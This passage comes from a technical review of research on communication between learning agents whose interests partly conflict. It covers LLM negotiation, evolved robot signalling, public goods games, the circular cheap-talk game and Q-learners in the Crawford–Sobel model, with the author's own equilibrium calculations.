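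The players were copies of the language model GPT-3.5. After each set of 500 games, Liao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the dialogues that had earned above-average rewards, and they repeated this up to ten times. The results against another copy of the same model were:

| | Selfish, before | Selfish, after | Prosocial, before | Prosocial, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 12.1 |
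| Games ending in agreement | 6.8% | 96.4% | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Pareto-optimal games | 2.2% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 89.6% |

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if neither player's score can rise without lowering the other's. Selfish players could earn an average reward of at most 7.5 and prosocial players at most 15, and both reached roughly 80% of their maximum.

Selfish models thus learned to agree but often missed a better division. If one player always took everything, the players would also agree, but their average score would be at most 5 because no player can score more than 10. The selfish models averaged 5.8, which suggests that they coordinated on something somewhat better. Their dialogues also grew shorter during training, while those of the prosocial models grew longer.

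This is only indirect evidence about how rewards create a code, because GPT-3.5 could already use English. Without a control in which the agents could not exchange messages, it is also hard to say how much the dialogue contributed. In the strictly competitive setting, the models learned to reach agreement with their copies but did not improve against GPT-4, so any skill they gained seems to have been specific to their training partner.

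Another experiment with language models did include a control without communication. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs submitted allocations from a limited supply, either after several turns of cheap talk or without any. Cheap talk helped most in the competitive setting, where it raised joint efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2% and the share of rounds in which the pair stayed within the supply from 21.8% to 69.5%.

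This pattern is nearly the reverse of that in the negotiation game, where only prosocial agents gained from talking. The models that produced this pattern already shared a language, and a round failed if they demanded too much, so both had a reason to coordinate despite their competing interests. The value of talking depends on what happens without it, so it can rise with conflict even if the messages become less candid.

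### Five degrees of relatedness in robots

*Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2010) comes closest to testing a full range of weights that agents could place on each other's rewards. In its evolutionary simulations, groups of eight robots searched for food in an arena that also contained poison. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Robots could also emit and see blue light. Only six robots fitted around the food, so a robot that led others there risked losing its place.

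In the main experiment, emitting blue light carried no direct penalty, so the signal was a form of cheap talk. The risk came from how other robots responded to it.

The experimenters varied how many robots in a group were clones of one another, giving average relatedness values of 0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 and 1. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when the recipient's benefit, multiplied by its relatedness to the helper, exceeds what the helper loses. A relatedness of $r$ therefore corresponds roughly to a reward weight of $w = r/(1+r)$. Mitri and colleagues did not make this conversion, but it gives the five treatments weights of 0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.43 and 0.50, covering the whole range from selfish to prosocial.

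Thirty separate populations evolved for 500 generations under each treatment. Reliability was scored from 0 to 1 by how well the direction of the blue light indicated the direction of the food. It rose with relatedness, with a correlation of 0.58. The robots' foraging performance also rose with relatedness, with a correlation of 0.64, but it did not differ significantly between relatedness 0.75 and 1, so partial relatedness was enough for most of the benefit.

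A control experiment supports the view that signals caused the improvement. When the robots could not see blue light, relatedness had no significant effect on performance. At relatedness 0, robots that could see the light had less reliable signals and performed worse than robots that could not. The blind robots' light accidentally carried some information about the food. Selection did not remove this information because no robot could use it, but did remove it when unrelated competitors could see the light.

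Signaling frequency was a poor measure of how much the robots communicated, and it did not correlate significantly with relatedness. Populations that signaled more performed worse when the robots were unrelated but much better when they were clones.

These results suggest that information changes gradually with shared interests, whereas the two reward settings suggested an all-or-nothing relationship. They do not show that two reinforcement learners would follow the same curve, because selection acted on whole controllers over hundreds of generations, and individual robots did not adjust their code to one another through reward.

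### Public goods games at different levels of conflict

In *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learners but varied the payoffs instead of the reward weight. In their two-player game, each agent has 4 coins and chooses whether to contribute them. The game multiplies the total contribution by a factor $f$ and splits the result equally. Contributing therefore costs an agent 4 coins and returns $2f$ coins to each player.

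A selfish agent gains from contributing when $f$ is above 2, and a prosocial one when $f$ is above 1. If an agent puts weight $w$ on its partner's payoff, the threshold is $f = 2(1-w)$, so raising $f$ encourages contributions in much the same way as raising $w$. This relationship between $f$ and $w$ follows from the payoffs, but Orzan and colleagues do not report it.

They trained each pair on four values of $f$ at once, using REINFORCE and the signaling and listening objectives of Eccles and colleagues. In some runs, both agents knew $f$ exactly. In others, both saw it with random noise and used a statistical model to interpret what they saw. The table shows how often agents contributed:

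| Factor $f$ | Both know $f$, silent | Both know $f$, messages | Both uncertain, silent | Both uncertain, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 3.5 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The effect is largest at $f = 1.5$, where both agents would be better off if both contributed, but each gains by keeping its coins. Orzan and colleagues interpret this as communication helping agents overcome the dilemma. Equilibrium theory gives no reason to expect this, because an agent that knows $f$ is 1.5 loses one coin by contributing, regardless of the messages exchanged or what its partner does.

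Better information about $f$ can't easily explain the effect either. If two uncertain agents pooled what they had seen, they would recognise $f = 1.5$ more often and should contribute less, but the agents in fact contributed four times as often.

The added training objectives are a plausible cause. An agent that always keeps its coins gets no reward from the listening objective, which rewards reacting to messages. Results with three players also fit this explanation. When all three knew $f$, messages reduced contributions at $f = 3.5$ from 0.95 to 0.33, even though contributing was each agent's best choice. At $f = 4.5$ and $5.5$, contributions fell from 1.00 to about 0.7. Messages seem to have made these agents less consistent, which looks like cooperation only when the consistent choice is to keep the coins.

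In another two-player experiment, only one agent knew $f$, and only that agent could send messages. A receiver with no statistical model of its own uncertainty ended up contributing at least 95% of the time at every value of $f$. At $f = 0.5$, each contribution cost the receiver 3 coins and gave the sender 1. Orzan and colleagues describe this as deception. A later journal version, *Learning in public goods games* (2025), also reports that informed agents exploit uncertain ones.

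If the four values of $f$ are equally common, the receiver's changed choices earned it about half a coin less per round than its choices in silence would have. A receiver in equilibrium would have gone back to ignoring the messages. But this receiver's training reward also included a bonus for listening, so it had a reason to keep responding even when doing so didn't improve its payoff in the game.

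## Neural agents on a continuous scale of conflict

The evolved robots covered nearly the full range of conflict, but they did not learn from individual reward. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks in a game of only a message and a response, and varied the conflict from none to total. The networks passed information even when their interests partly conflicted, which earlier work with standard reinforcement learning had failed to show. However, the game appears to have no informative equilibrium once there is any conflict, so the paper's conclusion that its results match Crawford and Sobel's theory is doubtful.

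### The circular game

The state is a direction on a circle, like a compass bearing. The sender's target $T_S$ is equally likely to be any angle, and the receiver's target lies $b$ degrees further round, at $T_R = T_S + b$. The sender sees its own target and sends one symbol. The receiver sees only the symbol and answers with an angle $a$. Each agent's loss is the angle between $a$ and its own target, measured the short way round:

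$$L_i = \min\big(|T_i - a|,\; 360^\circ - |T_i - a|\big).$$

If the sender's target is 100° and $b = 60°$, the receiver's target is 160°. An action of 130° gives each agent a loss of 30°, while an action of 160° gives the receiver no loss and the sender a loss of 60°.

On a circle, the bias $b$ can be at most 180°, which puts the two targets opposite each other. Moving the action one degree towards one target then moves it one degree away from the other, so the losses always add up to 180° and the game is constant-sum. At $b = 0°$, the agents have the same target and the same loss.

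A receiver with no information about the targets misses each one by 90° on average, whatever angle it chooses. An average loss below 90° for either agent therefore shows that the receiver got information from the message.

Noukhovitch and colleagues used seven biases, from 0° to 180° in steps of 30°. Both agents were small networks with two hidden layers, and each learned from its own loss alone. The sender learned by REINFORCE. The receiver could learn more directly, because the loss formula shows which way to move the angle to reduce the loss. The researchers chose not to pass the receiver's error signal back to the sender, although this is a popular technique.

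Training lasted 480,000 rounds. For each bias, a random search tried 100 combinations of settings, such as the learning rates and the number of symbols, and averaged each combination's results over five random seeds. The main results come from the combination with the lowest total loss at each bias.

### Total loss and information

The lowest total loss rose with the bias. At moderate biases the agents did clearly better than they would have without communicating, but around 120° communication became chaotic and conveyed negligible information. At 180° the messages were uninformative after some early instability. Even with identical targets the agents fell short of the best possible score, which Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute to the limited number of symbols and to unstable training. The number of symbols can't explain much of the shortfall, because even the smallest vocabulary in the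 search had 64 symbols, enough for a code that misses the target by only 1.4° on average.

The rise in total loss is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of it would occur even if the messages were perfect. When the receiver knows both targets exactly and chooses an angle between them, the two losses add up to $b$:

| Bias | Total loss with full information | Total loss in silence | Most that information can save |
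|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| 60° | 60° | 180° | 120° |
| 120° | 120° | 180° | 60° |
| 180° | 180° | 180° | 0° |

A plot of total loss against bias would therefore slope upwards even for agents that always revealed everything. Testing whether the messages themselves become less informative requires dividing the reduction in total loss by the largest reduction possible, which gives $(180° - L_S - L_R)/(180° - b)$. The collapse around 120° is better evidence that conflict reduced the information, because agents with full information could still have reduced their total loss by 60° at that bias.

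### How the agents divide the loss

Total loss also depends on where the receiver aims. Suppose $b = 60°$ and the sender divides the circle into four equal arcs, with one symbol for each. One symbol then means that the sender's target lies between 0° and 90°, and so that the receiver's target lies between 60° and 150°. A receiver that cares only about its own loss aims at the centre of its own arc, 105°. It could also aim halfway between the two arc centres, at 75°:

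| Receiver's aim | Receiver's average loss | Sender's average loss | Total | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of its own arc | 22.5° | 60° | 82.5° | 4,106 |
| Halfway | 32.5° | 32.5° | 65° | 2,113 |

The sender uses the same code in both rows, with messages that carry two bits of information, but the totals differ by 17.5°. A lower total therefore does not always mean a more informative code.

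In this example the total happens to favour the even split. With a very fine code it would favour neither. A receiver that knew the exact targets could take 0° and leave the sender 60°, or take 30° and leave the sender 30°, and the total would be 60° either way. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore propose choosing settings by the sum of the squared losses,

$$L_S^2 + L_R^2.$$

With exact knowledge, the sum of squares is 3,600 for the uneven split and 1,800 for the even one. The sum is provably lowest when the action lies halfway between the targets. The agents still train on their ordinary losses, and the new criterion is used only to choose among finished runs.

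A criterion that favors even splits is a sensible way to find runs in which neither agent dominates, but it may pick out runs in which the receiver is not yet playing its best response. A selfish receiver that has learned the four-arc code would not stay at the halfway point, because moving 30° further round would cut its loss from 32.5° to 22.5°.

### Exploitation of the sender

A variant in which the sender transmits a number instead of a symbol shows why each agent's loss should be examined separately. The sender's network outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and the message is a random draw from it. These messages appeared much more informative than symbols, and total losses were lower. But at biases of 120° and 150°, the receiver came close to hitting its own target every time, while the sender's loss was usually close to $b$. The sender would have had a lower loss,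 90°, if it had sent nothing.

Across the 100 combinations of settings at each bias, the sender's loss tended to exceed the receiver's by about $b$. At the two high biases, very few combinations left the sender better off than it would have been staying silent. Noukhovitch and colleagues infer that the receiver was using the message to find its own target, against the sender's interest. These runs would have looked like the most successful in the experiment if judged by total loss alone.

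Following work on animal signals, they call this manipulation and reserve the word "communication" for transfers of information that benefit both sides. In that work, "manipulation" can also mean a sender controlling a receiver, so "exploitation of the sender" is a clearer name for this case. Measures of causal influence can't distinguish this exploitation from communication either, since a receiver that exploits the sender responds strongly to its messages.

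The mutual-benefit test is easier to pass when the bias is smaller. If the receiver always hits its own target, the sender's loss is exactly $b$. At $b = 60°$, this loss is 30° smaller than the sender's loss in silence, so the outcome passes the test even though the receiver has made no concession. The same behaviour fails at $b = 120°$. Identical receiver behaviour can therefore count as communication at one bias and manipulation at another.

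Sender losses above 90° also mean that the exploited senders were playing badly, because they had not learned that they could do better by always sending the same message. The receiver then takes the same action every time, and the sender's average loss is exactly 90° against any receiver. No equilibrium of the circular game can therefore leave the sender with a loss above 90°.

Noukhovitch and colleagues found further evidence for this when they had the sender's network output the logarithm of the variance instead of the variance itself. Exploitation became much rarer, although the incentives were the same and only the way the network expressed its uncertainty had changed. The agents split the losses fairly evenly even at 120°, and they performed much better overall at both 120° and 150°. They suggest that the original senders did poorly because they were difficult to optimise.

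In other games a sender can lose from a code and still have no reason to abandon it. Take two equally likely states, two messages and a receiver that can guess the state or choose a safe act. The following payoffs are an invented example:

| Outcome | Receiver's payoff | Sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guess | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong guess | 0 | 0 |
| Safe act | 6 | 2 |

Without messages, the receiver would expect to earn 5 by guessing, so it chooses the safe act instead and the sender earns 2. With a perfect code, the receiver always guesses correctly and the sender earns only 1. Lying would earn the sender 0, and sending random messages would earn it 0.5 while the receiver still trusted them, so the honest code is an equilibrium even though the sender would earn more if no channel existed.

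Mutual benefit is thus a reasonable way to define communication, but information can persist without it. Noukhovitch and colleagues make the stronger claim that communication emerges only if both agents can benefit. That claim is based on the negotiation game, where agent A could protect its advantage by hiding its proposals, but the sender in the example above can't get the safe act back by changing any single message.

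### Why the circle has no stable arcs

Noukhovitch and colleagues did not work out the equilibria of their game. They compared their results with Crawford and Sobel's general conclusions, but those come from a game played on a line. Their own game is played on a circle, where the equilibria are different.

The following is an original calculation. It covers codes in which the receiver answers each message with one definite action. Suppose the messages lead to at least two different actions, and number these actions in order around the circle. Let $g_i$ be the gap between action $i$ and the next one. The sender always wants the action nearest its target, so it switches from one message to the next halfway between the two actions. The arc of sender targets that leads to action $i$ therefore stretches from $g_{i-1}/2$ behind the action to $g_i/2$ ahead of it. The centre of this arc lies

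$$\frac{g_i - g_{i-1}}{4}$$

ahead of the action.

The receiver wants to be $b$ ahead of the arc's centre. For the action to be its best response,

$$\frac{g_i - g_{i-1}}{4} + b = 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad g_i = g_{i-1} - 4b.$$

Each gap has to be $4b$ smaller than the one before, where $b$ is the bias. With a bias of 10°, gaps of 90°, 50° and 10° would have to be followed by one of −30°, which is impossible. Even if the gaps stayed positive all the way round the circle, the last would be followed by the first, which would have to be smaller than itself. So no such code is an equilibrium for any $b$ above 0°.

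The rule is essentially the same as for the line, where each interval is $4b$ longer than the one below it. On the line, the sequence can start with a short interval at the bottom and end with a long one at the top, but a circle has no bottom or top where it could start or end.

The restriction to definite actions fits the experiment because the receiver's network produces a single angle for each message. So when the messages are symbols and the bias is above 0°, the networks can only be in equilibrium if the messages don't affect the action. Both agents lose 90° on average in such an equilibrium, so if either loses less, they are not in equilibrium.

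Filipovich (2008), in *Divergencia de intereses e informatividad de los mensajes*, studied the same circle of targets but squared the distances, and states that no equilibrium divides the circle into intervals with a different message for each. This is compatible with the calculation above, which also works for squared losses because the sender still prefers the nearest action and the receiver still aims at the centre of its arc.

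Filipovich found another kind of informative equilibrium at the largest possible bias. The sender uses the same message for two opposite points, say north and south, and the receiver then picks east or west with equal probability. Both agents always miss by 90°. When losses are squared, their average loss works out a quarter lower than with silence, because they avoid the very large misses. So on the circle more conflict can allow more information, the reverse of what Crawford and Sobel found on the line.

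That equilibrium does not help the networks, because under the plain angular loss a guaranteed miss of 90° is no better than an average miss of 90°. The example does show why opposite rankings of the actions don't by themselves make communication worthless, as Wolitzky also cautions in the lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. Equilibria with random responses might also be informative under the angular loss at intermediate biases. The gap calculation doesn't rule those out, but a network that gives one angle per message can't play them.

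Communication may fail even when the players want almost the same thing, as Spector (2002) showed in *Failure of communication despite close preferences*. According to Filipovich, Spector's proof concerns the circle, where equilibria do not approach full revelation as the bias shrinks to zero. Spector (2000) had found in *Pure communication between agents with close preferences* that they do approach it on a line. Dilme (2023) found that a very small bias can also make communication very coarse in a version of Crawford and Sobel's model where the players' preferences are not smooth.

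### A code that keeps turning

If the circle has no informative equilibrium, continued learning can explain the agents' success at moderate biases. In the four-arc code with $b = 60°$, the receiver has learned to answer the first symbol with 105°. The sender used this symbol for targets between 0° and 90°, but it now does better to use it for targets between 60° and 150° and to shift the other symbols by 60° too. This lowers the sender's average loss from 60° to 22.5° and raises the receiver's from 22.5° to 60°. The receiver then moves all its actions forward by 60°, which restores its advantage, and the sender shifts again.

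After six such rounds the code has rotated all the way around the circle. At every step the messages carried two bits and the total loss stayed at 82.5°, far below the 180° loss without communication. Each symbol's meaning keeps changing, but every symbol is informative at every step. On a line, the same adjustments eventually reach the end of the scale, where the sender can't exaggerate any further, which is why the best-response process that Gordon and colleagues studied could converge.

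The chase can also produce an even split. As a rough model, suppose both agents adjust gradually, each at a speed proportional to the distance it wants to move. Let $x$ be how far the receiver's action is ahead of the centre of the sender's arc. The sender wants to reduce this lead to zero and the receiver wants to extend it to $b$. If $k_S$ and $k_R$ are their learning speeds, the two keep pace when $k_S x = k_R(b - x)$, or

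$$x = \frac{k_R}{k_S + k_R}\, b.$$

When both agents learn at the same speed, the action stays halfway between their targets, and each loses 32.5° in the four-arc example. If the receiver learns nine times as fast as the sender, the lead is 54°, and the sender loses 54° on average while the receiver loses about 23°. In this model the action stays closer to the faster learner's target, even though neither agent has a code that would last if both optimised fully.

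Several of the findings fit this account. Noukhovitch and colleagues mention in a footnote that their experiments "generally never converge to one policy" but that both agents keep their losses low. The receiver usually did better than the sender even with symbols, which would be expected if its more direct training method made it learn faster. With numerical messages and a poorly trained sender, the sender's loss exceeded the receiver's by about the whole bias, as the model predicts for a very slow sender.

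Earlier work also found that messages can keep carrying information without an equilibrium. In Martínez and Godfrey-Smith's simulations, populations with $C = 0$ kept communicating some information while their codes cycled, and Noukhovitch and colleagues cite a proof that this can happen in a constant-sum signaling game.

The model does not explain why agents with symbols did hardly better than silence at a bias of 120°. It predicts some gain over silence at every bias below 180°, including an even split of 60° each at 120°. The agents may have failed there possibly because the gain from information becomes too small to guide learning through the noise. Agents with the same biases did well at 120° and 150° once they could send numbers and their senders trained properly, so the point of collapse depends on the type of message and the quality of the training. It is therefore not the threshold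 that Crawford and Sobel derived.

To distinguish a turning code from a stable one, an experimenter could freeze the receiver at the end of training and keep training the sender. If the two were in equilibrium, the sender's loss would not fall any further. If the code were turning, the sender would adapt to the frozen receiver, and its loss would fall while the receiver's rose.

### The best of 100 searches

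Choosing the best of 100 combinations is reasonable for testing whether competing networks can transfer information at all, because one clear success averaged over five seeds is enough to show that they can. That result is much weaker evidence of what usually happens, and an experimenter who trained one pair with standard settings should not expect to match the published curve.

The lowest of many noisy results is also likely to be low partly by chance. Suppose all 100 combinations at some bias had a true total loss of 180°, and chance moved each five-seed average by about 4° in either direction. The lowest average would then be near 170°, which would look like slight communication. Chance can't explain large improvements over silence at moderate biases, but it could explain small ones near the point of collapse. Retraining the winning combination with new seeds would remove this effect.

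At 180°, the total loss is the same for every pair of agents, so the search could not use it to rank them. The choice of best run was therefore arbitrary, and the agents' separate losses in that run may not be typical.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also plotted all 100 combinations for six of the biases, showing each agent's loss separately. From these plots, they found that agents with symbols mostly shared the losses fairly, while agents with numerical messages mostly did not. The plots are better evidence of typical behaviour than the curve of best runs, though the range of settings in the search still determines what looks typical.

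The search drew each agent's learning rate separately from a range whose highest value was 100 times its lowest. If the code keeps changing, the ratio between these rates helps determine which agent does better. Choosing new settings for each bias could therefore change one agent's advantage over the other as well as the level of conflict. Using the same settings at every bias would isolate the effect of the incentives.

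## Reinforcement learners in the Crawford–Sobel game

The circular game had no informative equilibrium, at least among codes with one definite action per message, so it couldn't show whether learners reach such an equilibrium when one exists. In the original game, where states lie on a line, an experimenter can list the equilibria in advance. Condorelli and Furlan had two Q-learners play this game and found that they nearly always settle at or close to an equilibrium, usually an informative one. Calvano and colleagues let only the sender learn, against a receiver that always responds optimally, and proved that play never settles on any equilibrium once the bias is large enough. In their simulations, the changing messages were still more useful to both agents than the messages in the best equilibrium.

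### Two learners with fading exploration

Condorelli and Furlan's main simulations use the six-state game described earlier, with six messages for the sender and eleven actions for the receiver, spaced 0.1 apart. After each round, each agent applies the standard Q-learning update, which moves one entry in its table slightly towards the payoff it just received. Neither agent knows the bias or the other's payoffs. The temperature controlling their exploration starts at 1 and shrinks by the same tiny fraction every round, so exploration eventually disappears.

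The bias took 101 values, from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.005, with 1,000 independent runs at each. A run counted as converged once neither agent's choice probabilities had changed by more than 0.1% for 10,000 rounds in a row. The agents had up to ten million rounds to converge.

Agents can pass this test without being in equilibrium. Once exploration has nearly stopped, an agent still tries options it overestimates, and so corrects those estimates, but it may never retry an option it underestimates. Condorelli and Furlan therefore also compared the final strategies with exact best responses, and counted a run as an equilibrium only if each agent put less than 1% of its probability on inferior choices in every situation. Play nearly always ended at or near an equilibrium in which each message covers a block of neighbouring states.

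### Where play settles

The label for each of these equilibria lists how many states share each message, starting from the bottom of the scale. In 1-2-3, for example, state 0 has its own message, states 0.2 and 0.4 share a second, and the top three states share a third. The middle column below extends the earlier six-state table to the less informative groupings.

| Bias $b$ | Groupings that are equilibria | Where the learners ended |
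|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | Many, including full revelation | Full revelation near 0, then coarser groupings, reaching 1-2-3 at about 0.05 |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 1-2-3, 2-4, 1-5, babbling | 1-2-3 or 2-4 |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 2-4, 1-5, babbling | 2-4 or 1-5 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 1-5, babbling | 1-5 or babbling |
| above 0.3 | Babbling | Babbling |

Between 0.1 and 0.3 the learners thus reach either the most informative equilibrium or the next one down. This is an impressive result for biases just above 0.1, where they could also have ended at 1-5 or at babbling. It says much less above 0.2, where only two groupings are left and any equilibrium would be the best or the second best. (Babbling can't have been the usual outcome there, since Condorelli and Furlan report substantial information wherever an informative equilibrium exists.)

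When the bias is below 0.1, the learners do worse than the usual selection arguments predict. Full revelation is an equilibrium at every bias up to 0.1, but they play it only when the bias is almost zero. At a bias of 0.05, their messages remove only 56% of the uncertainty about the state. A bias can therefore affect which code learners find even when it is too small to make anyone abandon a fully revealing one.

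Information falls steadily as the bias rises, which equilibrium theory alone doesn't require.

### Near-indifferent senders

Condorelli and Furlan suggest that play shifts from a finer equilibrium to a coarser one when the sender becomes nearly indifferent between them. They infer this from the sender's average reward, which changes more smoothly with the bias than the receiver's does.

On average, though, the sender is never close to indifferent. With squared losses, its average equilibrium loss is the receiver's plus $b^2$, so moving from the 1-2-3 partition to 2-4 raises each agent's average loss by 0.02 at any bias. The sender's curve probably looks smoother only because $b^2$ rises smoothly and makes up a growing part of its loss. Near-indifference is a more plausible description of senders in particular states.

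In the 1-2-3 partition at a bias of 0.14, the receiver's actions are 0, 0.3 and 0.8. A sender in state 0 wants an action of 0.14. Its own message leads to an action 0.14 away from that, and the middle message leads to one 0.16 away, so it has little reason to prefer its own. At a temperature of 0.01, it would send the middle message about 35% of the time. A sender in state 0.4 is also close to indifferent and would send the top message about 27% of the time.

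The middle message now comes from lower states, and the receiver's best answer to it drops from 0.3 to 0.2. This makes the message more attractive in state 0, where the answer is only 0.06 away from what the sender wants. In state 0.4 the sender wants 0.54, and the top message is now the better choice. Once the sender has switched messages in both states, the code is 2-4, and the sender has no incentive to switch back in either state.

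At a bias of 0.11, the same temperature does not break up the grouping. The sender in state 0 picks the middle message only about 8% of the time, and the receiver's best response to that message stays at 0.3.

Full revelation can break down in the same way. At a bias of 0.08, a sender in state 0.2 wants the receiver to answer 0.28. The honest message gets an answer that is 0.08 too low, and the message for 0.4 gets one that is 0.12 too high. At a temperature of 0.01, the sender would exaggerate by sending the message for 0.4 about 31% of the time, enough to move the receiver's best answer to that message from 0.4 to 0.3. The new answer is only 0.02 from what the sender in state 0.2 wants. A sender in state 0.4, however, wants 0.48 and now gets 0.3 from the honest message, so it would do better with the message for 0.6, and the exaggeration spreads to higher states.

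At a bias of 0.04, even if the receiver lowered its answer to 0.3, the sender in state 0.2 would go back to reporting honestly and the sender in state 0.4 would keep sending the same message. The dividing line in both cases is a bias of 0.05, which is about where Condorelli and Furlan found play reaching 1-2-3. These calculations are not in their paper, and they simplify the process by holding the temperature fixed and ignoring the receiver's exploration. The match at 0.05 is encouraging, but nobody has tested the mechanism directly.

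### How far the result carries over

The main pattern held under every change Condorelli and Furlan made to the learning rule. They tried learning rates from 0.025 to 0.4 and varied the speed at which exploration faded by a factor of 16. Play came closer to the best equilibrium when exploration faded more slowly.

When the game allowed only three messages, the learners tended to find the most informative equilibrium possible with three. With nine, the sender learned not to use the extra ones, although learning took longer. Changing the number of actions to 9 or 21 made no substantial difference, and neither did replacing the squared loss with an absolute or fourth-power one. Increasing the number of states from six to nine made the results noisier. The tables are larger with nine states, so the agents visit each entry less often before exploration fades.

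In one variation, where lower states were more likely than higher ones, the receiver earned less than it would have by ignoring the messages, and the sender earned more than under babbling. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation, but suspect the cause is that the receiver sometimes has several equally good actions. This can't fully explain the receiver's loss, because any best response earns it at least as much as babbling does. The receiver must have settled on inferior responses.

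An earlier version of the paper, from 2023, used 21 states and 41 actions. At intermediate biases, its learners exchanged more information than the best equilibrium allows and often earned higher average payoffs than in that equilibrium. Their strategies were not quite best responses. At a bias of about 0.2, the receiver could have gained around 0.005 per round, roughly 10% of its average loss, by switching to its best response. More exploration brought the agents closer to equilibrium.

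In that version, ten senders and ten receivers also met in random pairs, to test whether a code can spread through a population. A message that worked with one receiver might therefore fail with the next. By the end of a run, all ten senders used the same code and the receivers gave nearly the same answers. Random matching thus avoids the incompatible codes that separately trained pairs may develop.

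### A receiver that adapts at once

Calvano and colleagues instead study an algorithm that advises people who understand how it behaves, such as one that suggests prices to hosts on a rental platform. The sender is a Q-learner. The receiver can choose any number as its action. It knows the sender's current strategy, including how often the sender explores, and always chooses the average of the states that could have led to the message.

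Exploration never stops completely in this model, because the temperature falls only to a small positive floor and a small share of messages, $\varepsilon$, stays purely random. The simulations used a floor of 0.0001, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, 21 states, 21 messages and a learning rate of 0.05.

When the bias is zero, babbling can't last. Suppose there are five states, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the sender picks among five messages at random. The receiver answers all of them with 0.5. If a small error in one estimate leads the sender to use message x in state 0 with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2, the receiver's answer to x falls to 0.455. The sender's loss from x then drops from 0.25 to 0.21 in state 0 and rises from 0.25 to 0.30 in state 1, so the sender uses x more in state 0 and less in state 1. Both changes push the receiver's answer further towards 0.

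This depends on a receiver that responds to even a very weak correlation between messages and states, unlike the receiver in Eccles and colleagues' digit-sum task.

### Why full revelation is still missed

The same sensitivity works against a perfect code, because a receiver that allows for random messages moves its answers toward the middle of the scale. Suppose the sender has a fully honest code but sends a random message 20% of the time. The receiver answers the message for state 0.1 with 0.18 and the message for state 0 with 0.10. In state 0.1 the sender therefore does better by exaggerating and sending the message for state 0, even though both agents want the same action. The receiver then gets the lowest message from higher states as well, so it raises its answer to that message, and states near the ends of the scale start to share messages.

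When $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the receiver is not nearly cautious enough to make such a lie worthwhile. But exploration is much higher in the early rounds, and a grouping that forms then can persist after exploration has faded because it is also an equilibrium.

Calvano and colleagues worked out which equilibria can survive. When exploration is rare enough, the learning process can settle on an equilibrium if, and only if, it meets three conditions:

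- States that share a message are neighbours, with no gaps.
- The middle state, 0.5, shares its message with no other state. The receiver answers an unused message with 0.5, since only random exploration produces it, and that is exactly what a sender in the middle state wants.
- Neighbouring groups differ in size by at most one state. If they differed by two, the sender at the edge of the larger group would be indifferent between the two messages. A Q-learner would then send both equally often, which moves the receiver's answers and breaks the tie.

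These conditions limit how uninformative the messages can be. With 21 states, the least informative grouping that satisfies them is 4-3-2-1-1-1-2-3-4. Even with this grouping, the average loss is 0.0018, against 0.0917 for babbling, so the agents get about 98% of the gain from full revelation. The normalised mutual information is only 0.68, but the remaining errors are small and add little to the loss. The guarantee gets stronger as the number of states grows, because the size of the largest group grows only with the square root of that number.

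All the simulations without a bias converged, and the worst result exactly equaled this floor. The median of 1,000 runs that began with babbling was 98.6% of the possible gain. The median was 99.5% for runs that began with a perfectly honest code, but none of these runs kept the code intact.

### Why no equilibrium survives a bias

The picture changes once the bias exceeds

$$\frac{1}{2(K-1)},$$

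where $K$ is the number of states. This is half the distance between neighbouring states, or 0.025 with 21 states and 0.1 with six. Above it, Calvano and colleagues proved, the learning process has no chance of settling on any equilibrium, provided exploration is rare but never stops. They had also shown that if the sender's strategy settles at all, it must settle close to an equilibrium. So it never settles.

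Above this bias, every equilibrium groups some states together, which leaves more messages than groups. If the sender doesn't use the spare messages, they arrive only through random exploration, equally often from every state, so the receiver answers them with 0.5. This is a problem because a sender whose state is a little below the middle of the scale wants almost exactly that answer.

The 1-2-3 grouping with six states shows how this happens. At a bias of 0.12, a sender in state 0.4 gets an action 0.22 away from the one it prefers if it sends its group's message, but only 0.02 away if it sends an unused message. The sender therefore switches to the unused message, and the grouping is no longer an equilibrium. Yet this is one of the groupings that Condorelli and Furlan's learners settled on.

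The sender could instead use the spare messages as synonyms. Two messages are synonyms only if the sender sends them in the same states in exactly the same proportions, and learning doesn't maintain those proportions. If the sender sends one slightly more often in higher states, the receiver responds to it with a higher action. The sender gains more from that action in higher states than in lower ones, so it sends the message relatively more in higher states, and the difference grows.

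Babbling is no exception. The theorem sets no upper limit on the bias, so it applies even where babbling is the only equilibrium.

### The rotating code

The simulations show what happens instead. At the top of the scale, one or more groups of states keep stable messages. Below them the code keeps changing, in a pattern that Calvano and colleagues call an escalator. With 21 states and a bias of 0.1, it runs roughly as follows (the particular states are chosen for illustration):

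1. States 0.20 and 0.30 each have their own message. The sender in 0.20 wants an action of 0.30, so it starts to use the message for 0.30.
2. The receiver now hears that message from both states and lowers its answer to 0.25. The sender in 0.30 wants 0.40, so it turns to a message from higher up.
3. Senders in other states do the same, including the lowest. Eventually only random exploration produces the message that once meant 0, and the receiver's answer to it rises to 0.5.
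4. The sender in 0.40 wants exactly 0.50. It discovers the abandoned message while exploring and adopts it, which also separates it from the lower states that had been imitating it. The receiver learns to read the message as 0.40.
5. The sender in 0.30 wants 0.40, so it starts to use this message too, and the imitation begins again.

Senders keep switching to higher messages, while each message comes to mean a lower state as senders in lower states adopt it. A message that reaches the bottom falls out of use, and random exploration then brings it back near the middle with a new meaning. In the circular game, the code could keep rotating without this step because the scale had no ends.

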